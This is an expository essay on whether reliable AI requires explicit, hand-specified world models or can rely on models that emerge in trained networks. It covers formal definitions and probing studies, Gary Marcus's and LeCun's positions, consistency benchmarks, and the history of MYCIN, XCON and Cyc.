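# Explicit and Emergent World Models as a Basis for Reliable AI

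## What a world model is and what reliability asks of it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain, such as a chessboard or the atmosphere, and of how that state changes, which a system uses to predict or to act. Some researchers argue that people can depend on an AI system only if it has an explicit world model, one whose states and rules people can read and check because they are written as, for example, a database, logical axioms, equations or code. Others answer that a network can form an emergent world model on its own while training on another task, such as predicting the next word. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about definitions, since "world model" and "reliable" each have several meanings.

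A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it (Liang, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model is a big network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that many people were surprised that next-token prediction led to grammar, working code and factual recall. Nobody specifies what the weights should represent, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether they represent anything like a map or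 a board.

### A line of five positions

In the core of most definitions, as given by the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model uses a transition rule to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The state is everything about a situation that affects what can happen next. Definitions differ beyond this core, and another survey, *World Models* (2026), found none that is universally accepted. The label now also covers video generators that don't take actions as input. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the term to mean a lasting record of particular things that a system updates as the world changes.

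*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The agent starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left, moves right or stays. Moving left from position 1 or right from position 5 is illegal. The whole world model fits in a table of fifteen entries, one for each combination of position and move. Thirteen entries give the next position, and the other two are marked "illegal".

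Now suppose that an observer sees only the moves. "Right, stay" ends at position 2, and so does "right, right, left". After a hundred moves there are more possible histories than anyone could list, but still only five possible positions. An observer who knows the current position can discard the history, and this is most of what makes a world model useful.

The term "world model" loses this usefulness if it is defined too broadly. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model of the usual kind counts as a world model if the state is the entire text so far and the transition rule is "append the next token". The construction is formally correct. In the line example, it means keeping the full list of moves and calling the list a state. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" are then two different states, and nothing requires a model to give the same answers after both. Because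 every such language model meets this definition, it can't help anyone decide which ones to depend on.

### Soundness and coherence

A model is sound if it never produces a continuation that the true rules forbid. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) require the model to pick a legal move after any legal history that has a legal continuation, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound. Soundness is weaker than a full match with the rules, which would also require the model to allow every legal continuation. Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness because learning a full match from samples is impossible in general, even for quite simple formal languages, while learning a sound model is at least possible under reasonable assumptions.

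On the line, soundness is easy to achieve. A program that outputs "stay" after every history is perfectly sound, but it contains no information about the agent's position.

Such a program lacks coherence. A coherent program treats histories that end in the same state alike and distinguishes histories that end in different states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base their tests on a classic theorem about formal languages. Two histories that end in the same state have exactly the same legal continuations. When they end in different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, though the difference may take several moves to appear. For example, all three moves are legal at positions 2 and 3, so comparing single next moves does not distinguish them. The sequence "left, left" does, because it is legal from 3 but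 not from 2.

A predictor can therefore be almost always right and still lack the state. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its next-move predictions are exactly right after every possible history, but nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee this. For example, a predictor that treats all three moves as legal after every history is right at three of the five positions on the original line. On a line of 1,000 positions, it is right at 998, or 99.8%, though it has no more information about the agent. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. Choosing a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of states.

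In the later study, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on random walks along the line. Every network's top choice of next move was always legal, but always choosing "stay" would have been legal too. They then measured inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learner favours when several fit its data. They gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, retrained each network on a small set of labelled histories, and looked at how it labelled other histories. They repeated this with many labellings. A network that sorts histories by position should give "right, stay" and "right, right, left" the same label under every labelling.

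The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.483 for labelling histories alike when they lead to the same position and 0.677 for separating histories that lead to different positions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older design, the LSTM, which updates a running memory at each move, scored 0.782 and 0.921. So the shortfall depends a good deal on the network's design and isn't inevitable with next-move training. The test is also demanding, because a network might track the position well enough for its original task and still fail to reuse it when a new task comes with little data.

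### Who wrote it, who can read it, and what depends on it

It helps to ask three separate questions about a world model: who wrote it, whether people can read it, and whether the system's behaviour depends on it. People often argue as if calling a model "explicit" answered all three.

If a programmer types in the fifteen-entry table, it is a hand-specified model. A language model could instead write the table as code, which people could read and check just as well. Engineers could also train a separate component to predict the next position. This component is a learned simulator. Engineers design its role, but its contents come from data, so people know where the model is but may not be able to read it. If the world model is emergent, people have to find it first. A system also may not depend on the world model it contains. A robot could store the typed table in memory but steer by a routine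 that never consults it, in which case the table would be explicit and correct but have no effect on how the robot steers.

For models inside networks, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition precise enough to test. Let w be the world and α(w) the data that the network receives from it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity, and the rest turns that activity into an output. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, applied to the activity, gives a simplified description φ of the world:

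g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

On the line, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is a number from 1 to 5. The function g must be simple because a complicated enough g could compute the position by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. In practice, researchers usually require g to be linear, a weighted sum. The equation need hold only approximately, so a network that combines a world model with a bag of heuristics can also satisfy it. A bag of heuristics is a set of many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers without one general rule behind them.

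Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could get the same description directly from the input. The line fails this condition because the position is always one plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, which is already a weighted sum of the input. Finding the position inside a network would therefore show nothing about what training achieved. If the rules instead allowed a left move at position 1 and kept the agent there, the sum would no longer work, and the same finding would be informative about training.

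They call a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function could get it from the output either. (Other writers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly as networks grow.) The line meets this condition because the legal next moves are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, so they don't reveal the position. They also allow for "local" world models, which operate on only some of a network's inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will contain local ones at best.

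Two features of the definition matter for reliability. First, it concerns a system's internals rather than its performance. A look-up table could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, but Li and colleagues would not say it has a model of the game. Second, the definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions for later work, so a network could satisfy it and still have the wrong transition rule.

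Researchers check such claims with two tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the agent's position, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds on histories outside its training data, the activity carries that fact in a form the probe can read. An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable, in the world or inside a network, made to see what depends on it. Researchers might overwrite the activity for position 2 with the activity for position 5 and check whether the network stops proposing "right".

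The two tools can give different answers. They agreed in a case that Li and colleagues cite, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable, and the network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, trained 24 networks on chess games and concluded that in most of them the board a probe could read had no causal role in choosing the next move. A successful probe therefore shows that information can be read from a network, but not whether the network depends on it.

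### What people mean by reliable

The most common measure is average accuracy on examples held back from training. Liang explains that such a test estimates how a system will perform on new data from the same distribution, which is a strong condition. That condition fails under distribution shift, when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those it was trained on. For example, a network might be trained on agents that wander at random and then used on one that goes straight to the far end of the line. If the network tracks the agent's position, everything it needs is unchanged, but if it relies on the habits of random wanderers, it may go badly wrong. This is the best reason to hope that a world model brings reliability, but a world model can also become wrong when the environment changes. If the line gains a sixth position, the table that was perfect for five will forbid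 a legal move.

Average accuracy per step also doesn't show how often a system completes a long run without error. If a system gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run of 60 steps, the length of a full game of Othello, is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94.2%. If the errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are error-free. The lowest possible share is exactly 94%, which occurs when no run has more than one error, so the independent case is close to the worst case for that average.

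Reliability also requires consistency, which means that a system that succeeds once succeeds again on the same task or a close variant of it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, twenty times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all twenty tries was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single tries and second on this stricter measure, so the two measures rank systems differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested rewordings of a standard set of school mathematics problems. The median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the problems it solved in their original wording. Randomness in how models choose their words doesn't fully explain such failures, since *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found substantial inconsistency across paraphrases with that randomness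 switched off.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from Google, is the broadest recent measure of this gap on easy questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for sixteen correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

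Real errors can be far from independent. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have got sixteen out of sixteen in about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4% of them because its mistakes cluster on particular questions.

These figures don't give the failure rate on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it, and human raters averaged just 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The exam is also only slightly relevant to world models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone for 23%. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has the state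 wrong from the start. Only six of the 136 families concern cause and effect or everyday physics, where a faulty transition rule would be the likely explanation for an error.

A guarantee differs in kind from any score. Balogh and Jelasity's method searches for legal histories that cause a network to make an illegal move. Such a search can refute soundness but can never establish it. With the fifteen-entry table, the proof is short. Each of the thirteen legal entries leads to one of the five positions, so a program that consults the table before every move, and makes only moves the table permits, will never make an illegal one. This is an example of verification, which means checking or proving that a system meets a stated requirement, given a model. Model validation checks whether the model matches the part of the world it is meant to describe, which the proof doesn't establish. If the agent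 is a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, the table will sometimes put it at position 4 when it is really at 3, even though every step of the proof is correct.

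## The argument for hand-specified models of objects, causation and time

The proof about the agent on the line works because there is a table to reason from. Gary Marcus wants AI systems to have explicit models for a more basic reason, which is that he thinks systems without them lose track of ordinary facts. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where someone's clothes were after they had been dropped off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked up. Its output was "at my mom's house". In another test, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and the output gave the new total as seventeen.

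Both answers are of the right kind, a place and a number, and a system can learn which kind of answer fits from how people use words. To get the correct place or number, it needs a record of the situation that it updates as the situation changes. Marcus argues that GPT-2 had no such record.

### Ants, databases and Harry Shearer

Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of particular things in some part of the world. The model can leave things out and even contain mistakes. One of his examples is an ant that wanders off in search of food. It navigates by dead reckoning, updating an estimate of its position as it moves, so it can walk straight home without retracing its path. Like the agent's position on the line, this estimate replaces the whole history of moves.

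Ordinary software works this way too. A video game stores each character's location and possessions, a word processor stores the document, and a database might store people's addresses. A programmer can point to where the program keeps a fact and to the procedure that changes it. Nobody can do this for a language model. This shows only that any records the model has aren't explicit, though Marcus takes it as a sign that the model has none. An emergent world model would be invisible until someone found it with a probe.

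Marcus attributes hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, to the same lack of an explicit world model. ChatGPT once described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor and comedian, as British. Shearer's birthplace, Los Angeles, is on the first page of his Wikipedia entry, which was very probably in the training data. Marcus argues that the system had no record of Shearer to look up, so it rebuilt an answer from many fragments of text, and small details of the context could change that answer.

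A database would fix this error, and many chatbots can now search the web. Marcus calls that a partial workaround, and a chatbot can retrieve the right page and still write something else. A database also helps only with questions whose answers somebody has thought to store.

### The argument in premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. To reason dependably about the world, a system must keep track of particular things, of what causes what, and of when events happen.
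2. Networks trained on prediction do not form stable representations of these.
3. Explicit models do represent them stably.
4. So dependable AI needs explicit models.

The first premise rests mainly on what "dependable" means. If it means giving right answers in any situation that might come up, a system that confuses two different states will eventually give a wrong answer because of the confusion. The premise can be false for a narrow task. DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level with almost no explicit model of the bricks, ball or paddle. But Marcus cites a test on the game Breakout in which moving the paddle up a few pixels drastically reduced the performance of systems of this type. So how much a system needs to track depends on how much its situations will vary.

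The second premise is empirical, and most of the dispute is about it. Marcus's cleanest evidence is a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0010 go to 0010 and 1010 to 1010 quickly conclude that the output equals the input. The networks copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 they typically returned 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding layers or units didn't help. The rule f(x) = x gives the right answer for every x because it applies to a variable and doesn't depend on particular examples. In a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus concluded more generally that networks are good at interpolating between examples and poor at extrapolating beyond them.

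The experiment shows clearly how a network can fit its examples and miss the rule. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a language model, which has a different design and was trained on far more of the cases it will meet. For language models, Marcus relies on collected errors, such as invented book titles and illegal chess moves, and from these he concluded in 2025 that the models never form a proper model of anything. Yet in the same essay he accepted one solid result, a network that seems to represent the board in the game Othello. If prediction can produce a world model even once, the premise has to be about how often it does so and how good the result is, rather than whether it is possible.

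The third premise is also empirical. Explicit records are certainly stable, since a database entry stays the same however someone phrases the query, but it is much less certain that anyone can fill them with the right contents for a domain as open as everyday life.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that only an explicit model could do the job. A learned simulator, for example, might be stable without being readable.

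Marcus also wrote in 2020 that most knowledge has to be learned and that "pure prewiring will never suffice", because the world keeps changing. He proposed a hybrid of learning and symbol manipulation, which applies rules to variables as algebra does. Researchers call such hybrids neurosymbolic. In his version, people would supply initial frameworks for time, space and causality, and the system would learn most of the rest.

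### Sound reasoning from rules that are usually true

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what explicit knowledge would add. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a project to write common sense down as logical axioms. He and Marcus argue that developers train language models to give plausible answers, which may not be correct. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including the ability to explain each answer down to the source of every fact it used, revise earlier conclusions when new information arrives, and identify what it doesn't know.

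They illustrate the method with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program starts from the situation, written in logic, and six axioms:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
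- When something makes you happy, you smile.

To prove that the person is smiling, the program then assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the statements two at a time. From the first two axioms it infers that people love their daughters, and so that this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption, and the chain of steps also serves as the explanation.

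Every step is logically valid, but the axioms are only true by default. For example, some people don't love their children. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and they warn that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong. If each of the six axioms holds in 99% of cases and the exceptions are independent, all six hold together about 94% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. With a hundred separate premises of the same quality, all of them would hold only 37% of the time. The conclusion may still be true when a premise fails, and real chains reuse premises, so 37% is a lower bound on how often the conclusion is true. Explicit reasoning doesn't guarantee correct answers, but when an answer is wrong, people can find the premise that failed and correct it for every later use.

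Lenat and Marcus want to combine the two kinds of system. A reasoner like Cyc could check a language model's statements, and the language model could translate English into logic for the reasoner. An early attempt shows why the translation matters. They asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked nearly right, but it represented the date as touching the object.

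Lenat and Marcus also describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases were very noisy, so Cyc searched for a causal chain that could account for each one. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early-onset osteoporosis. It also implied that such patients would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which gave researchers a second, independent prediction to check in the patient database. The correlation alone could not have provided this prediction. Lenat and Marcus don't report how often such predictions held.

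### What infants know about objects

Marcus draws on developmental psychology to argue that people should supply frameworks for objects, space and time rather than leave a system to learn them. He quotes Elizabeth Spelke, who argued in 1994 that children can hardly learn the properties of objects, persons or places unless they can already single these things out. Such knowledge also narrows the hypotheses that a learner has to search. Engineers already build some prior knowledge into convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image, so the network needn't learn separately what a stroke looks like in each corner. This design improved the recognition of handwritten digits in 1989.

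Marcus would like to build in much more. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he wrote general axioms about containers, for example that two separate objects can't overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. The axioms aren't specific to kettles, but the hope is that a robot could use them to work out where water will leave a kettle of unfamiliar shape. When asked where water can leave a kettle with its lid on, GPT-2 answered "the top half of the kettle".

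Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, describe what infants bring to learning as "start-up software". Infants track objects over time, expect them to persist and to be solid, and discount physically implausible paths. Children can then learn new tasks quickly because the same physics applies. Lake and colleagues say their case holds whether this knowledge is innate or learned very early, and they expect that future neural networks might acquire it from experience with related tasks. So the infant evidence supports having a model of objects before learning much else, but it doesn't show that engineers must write one.

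The evidence is also mostly about the speed of learning. A network can train on more text than anyone could read, so it doesn't have to learn from as little data as a child does. If it learned slowly that objects persist, that knowledge might still be as firm as an infant's. Marcus replied in 2020 that learning from a nearly blank slate had so far proved unreliable, so the argument again depends on its second premise.

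### Do people have world models?

By 2022 newer language models were answering that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The blogger Scott Alexander retested six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and found that an updated version clearly got four right. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that the models had improved on individual examples but still had no cognitive model of the world. He added Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could not have noticed any questions on which the newer version did worse. Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

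Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find such failures, but he disputed what the failures would prove. He thought people have world models only approximately, as messy patterns of thought that resemble a tidy formal model when they work well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. Adults make similar mistakes when they aren't concentrating, and people accept absurd situations in dreams. Alexander suggested that the brain begins with pattern matching and builds up layers of abstraction until some of them work like logic. If so, a larger network might do the same, though his confidence in this account was close to 50%.

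Silly mistakes alone don't show that a system has no world model, because a five-year-old has some model of the world and still makes them. This argument doesn't depend on GPT-3 reasoning about as well as a five-year-old, which one child and a short list of questions can't establish.

Marcus's answer avoids the question of what world models people have. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he wrote that he would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic. He wants AI to combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the computing power of digital machines, so he considers ordinary human performance too low a standard. This is a reasonable goal for engineers, but it gives no reason to think that networks lack world models.

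It is more useful to distinguish errors that stay the same from errors that change. A database that wrongly lists Shearer as British will give that answer every time until someone corrects that one entry. Marcus describes ChatGPT as calling Shearer British one day and American another, depending on the context. His definition requires stability, which these varying answers lack, whereas a consistent error could come from a stable but mistaken model.

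Unstable answers don't prove that the information inside a language model is unstable. Marcus's own 2025 essay cites research by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models can encode simple facts faithfully but fail to express them faithfully. Marcus suspects that the encoding would also fail for more complex material. If the fault lies in how a model turns its internal record into output, engineers might repair it without adding an explicit world model, but users will get unreliable answers until they do.

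Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, think language models contain small-scale models of reality. The magazine judged that the evidence so far pointed instead to bags of heuristics. Observed errors can't settle the question, because a patchy world model and a large bag of heuristics can produce much the same mistakes.

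### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the convolutional network, agrees with Marcus that AI needs a world model but disagrees about where it should come from. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, LeCun argued in a 2022 position paper that people can act well in unfamiliar situations because they can learn models of how the world works. He wants machines to learn such models too, so he proposes a learned simulator.

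LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to build such systems at a start-up called AMI. Its first funding round reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the systems will be reliable. DreamerV3, an AI agent that improves its behaviour by imagining future scenarios in a learned world model, provides better support.

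LeCun's position contradicts the assumption that world models must be explicit. But if people can't read what the simulator has learned, they lose the main benefit that Lenat and Marcus claimed for explicit knowledge, the ability to trace a wrong answer to a faulty premise.

### Marcus's view in 2026

Marcus has changed his mind about what current systems can do, but not about what reliable AI needs. In March 2026, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) still called neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to trustworthy systems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, and 99% with different software connecting it to the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on each environment, recording details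 such as the current level, the lengths of its mechanisms and what each control did.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) now accepts that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models to some unknown extent, and calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating. A year earlier, he wrote that language models never form proper world models. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

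The result supports part of Marcus's case, because a leading system did some of its most impressive work with an explicit model. But Astra wrote the model itself, whereas Marcus was still telling Marketplace in December 2025, in *Large language models versus world models* (2025), that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. Nothing in the ARC Prize report shows that anyone did so for these environments.

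It is also unclear how Astra came to work this way, and Marcus complains that OpenAI has revealed little about it. Engineers may have added machinery for handling symbols, or Astra may have learned to keep such notes during training. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that the first widely accepted artificial general intelligence would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, without people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of the sort Marcus favours. If training alone produced Astra's notes, that would support Alexander's forecast, even though the notes are the kind of model Marcus had asked for.

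## Expert systems, Cyc and the frame problem

Engineers have already tried hand-specified models on a large scale. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as choosing an antibiotic. The best of these did the job well but failed on cases slightly outside it. In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc to supply the common sense these systems lacked. By then, researchers who used logic had also found that even a full list of actions and their effects doesn't tell a program what stays the same when something happens.

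### MYCIN

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. Most of its knowledge took the form of if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives Rule 36 as a typical example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

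The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but enters only 0.8 for "anaerobic". MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with strength 0.4, MYCIN applies that 0.4 to the remaining doubt:

0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.688

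This formula treats every rule as separate evidence. Nine rules of strength 0.4 raise a conclusion to 0.99 even if all nine rest on the same underlying fact, so the physicians who wrote the rules had to check for overlaps themselves. They also had to account for MYCIN ignoring any conclusion weaker than 0.2. For example, two rules of strength 0.1 combine to only 0.19, so MYCIN would ignore an organism supported by those two rules alone. A person setting the number on one rule therefore often had to think about the others, even though the rules looked like independent pieces of knowledge.

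MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one, then looked for rules that could establish their conditions. When no rule could establish a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information. At any prompt, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it, or HOW to see how MYCIN had reached an earlier conclusion. Lenat and Marcus's 2023 list of requirements for trustworthy AI includes much the same feature.

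The team also tested MYCIN more carefully than most AI developers of the time tested their programs. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded trial on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student.

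MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the trial is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The raters also disagreed about which treatments were acceptable, so MYCIN's 65% score doesn't mean that a third of its advice was dangerous. In one case, four raters prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four marked it unacceptable. MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the actual microbe in all ten cases. However, someone had already summarized the medically relevant facts about each patient before the program received them.

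In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect their own limits. When he told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without urgent treatment for the diarrhoea the patient would most likely die long before then. McCarthy also pointed out that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

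MYCIN's knowledge was explicit, but it was hardly a world model. MYCIN analysed a patient's condition at one point in time and had no transition rule for how it would develop. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, adds that the rules didn't separate causes from definitions or chance associations. A rule linking *E. coli* with left-handed patients at one hospital would have had the same form as one about streptomycin's effect on hearing. The team had hoped to use the rules to teach students medicine but found that they couldn't, because the rules left out the mechanisms that explained them.

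The same chapter reports that McCarthy told MYCIN a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this. The program had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but evidently nothing connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

Brittleness was only part of the reason MYCIN never reached hospital wards. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions on a kind of computer that hospitals didn't own. The team largely stopped work on MYCIN's medical knowledge in 1978. They said no one could prove its conclusions correct, because rules of thumb don't guarantee correct answers.

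### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON's task depended less on common sense. It checked orders for computers from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. DEC had designed the components itself, so in principle somebody at the company knew each relevant fact. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

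The catalogue kept changing, however. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, says that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program in 1980 with about 750 rules, and that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it. It had 2,500 rules when Polit wrote in the mid-1980s. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the number at 6,200, with about half changing every year, which works out to about twelve every working day.

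Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. The difficulty came from interactions between rules. In such a program, several rules can apply at once, and the software that runs them selects which acts first. An engineer who changes one rule may therefore alter the behaviour of others, and can't tell which ones by reading the rules.

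### What Cyc was for

In the 1970s Lenat wrote AM, which proposed mathematical ideas by following rules of thumb about what is interesting, and then Eurisko, which could also revise its rules of thumb. Both made promising discoveries at first and then stalled. He concluded that a general AI would need a vast store of common sense to fall back on. In 1984 he began to build one at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's fifth-generation computer project.

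Lenat intended people to write only the first part of Cyc's knowledge by hand. He predicted that a large enough store of hand-written knowledge would prime a "knowledge pump", and that Cyc would then learn by reading text and running its own experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Lenat argued that people had to write the first part because no book contains it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), an article on the project's first decade, gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible, but their heart isn't; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Writers leave such facts out because their readers would find them confusing or insulting.

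Cyc's staff wrote these assertions in CycL, a language based on formal logic. This one means that every tree is a plant:

`(#$genls #$Tree-ThePlant #$Plant)`

The predicate `#$genls` relates a collection to a larger collection, and `#$isa` relates a single thing to a collection it belongs to. A general rule connects the two, with question marks for variables:

`(#$implies (#$and (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET) (#$genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET)) (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))`

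If someone adds that a particular oak is a tree, Cyc substitutes the oak for `?OBJ`, trees for `?SUBSET` and plants for `?SUPERSET`, and infers that the oak is a plant. The rule works for any object, including those its writers hadn't thought of. CycL can also express that every animal with a backbone has a female animal as its biological mother. From this Cyc can infer that a particular frog had a mother without any record of which frog she was, whereas a simple table of names and parents has no entry for an unidentified mother.

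A store this large will contain contradictions, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into microtheories, contexts that must each be consistent but may contradict one another. One microtheory could include the assertion that vampires don't exist, while another, for Bram Stoker's novel, includes the assertion that Dracula is a vampire. A microtheory can inherit from a more general one, as geometry does from mathematics, so people don't have to repeat the shared assertions. But the program then has to work out which contexts are relevant to a question, and a tourist's request for directions to Dracula's castle, for example, requires knowledge of both the novel and the real world.

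### What forty years of work produced

| Date | Size | Labour and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, Lenat's estimate for the finished system | at least 250,000 rules | at least 1,000 person-years, probably double |
| 1995 | about 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written axioms | about 100 person-years |
| 2002 | | 600 person-years, $60 million |
| 2017 | 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions | about 2,000 person-years |
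| Total after 40 years | about 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was close to what his team put in, but he greatly underestimated how many assertions Cyc would need before it could start learning on its own. It ended up with roughly fifty to a hundred times as many as he had expected, though the units may not match exactly, and it still hadn't reached that point.

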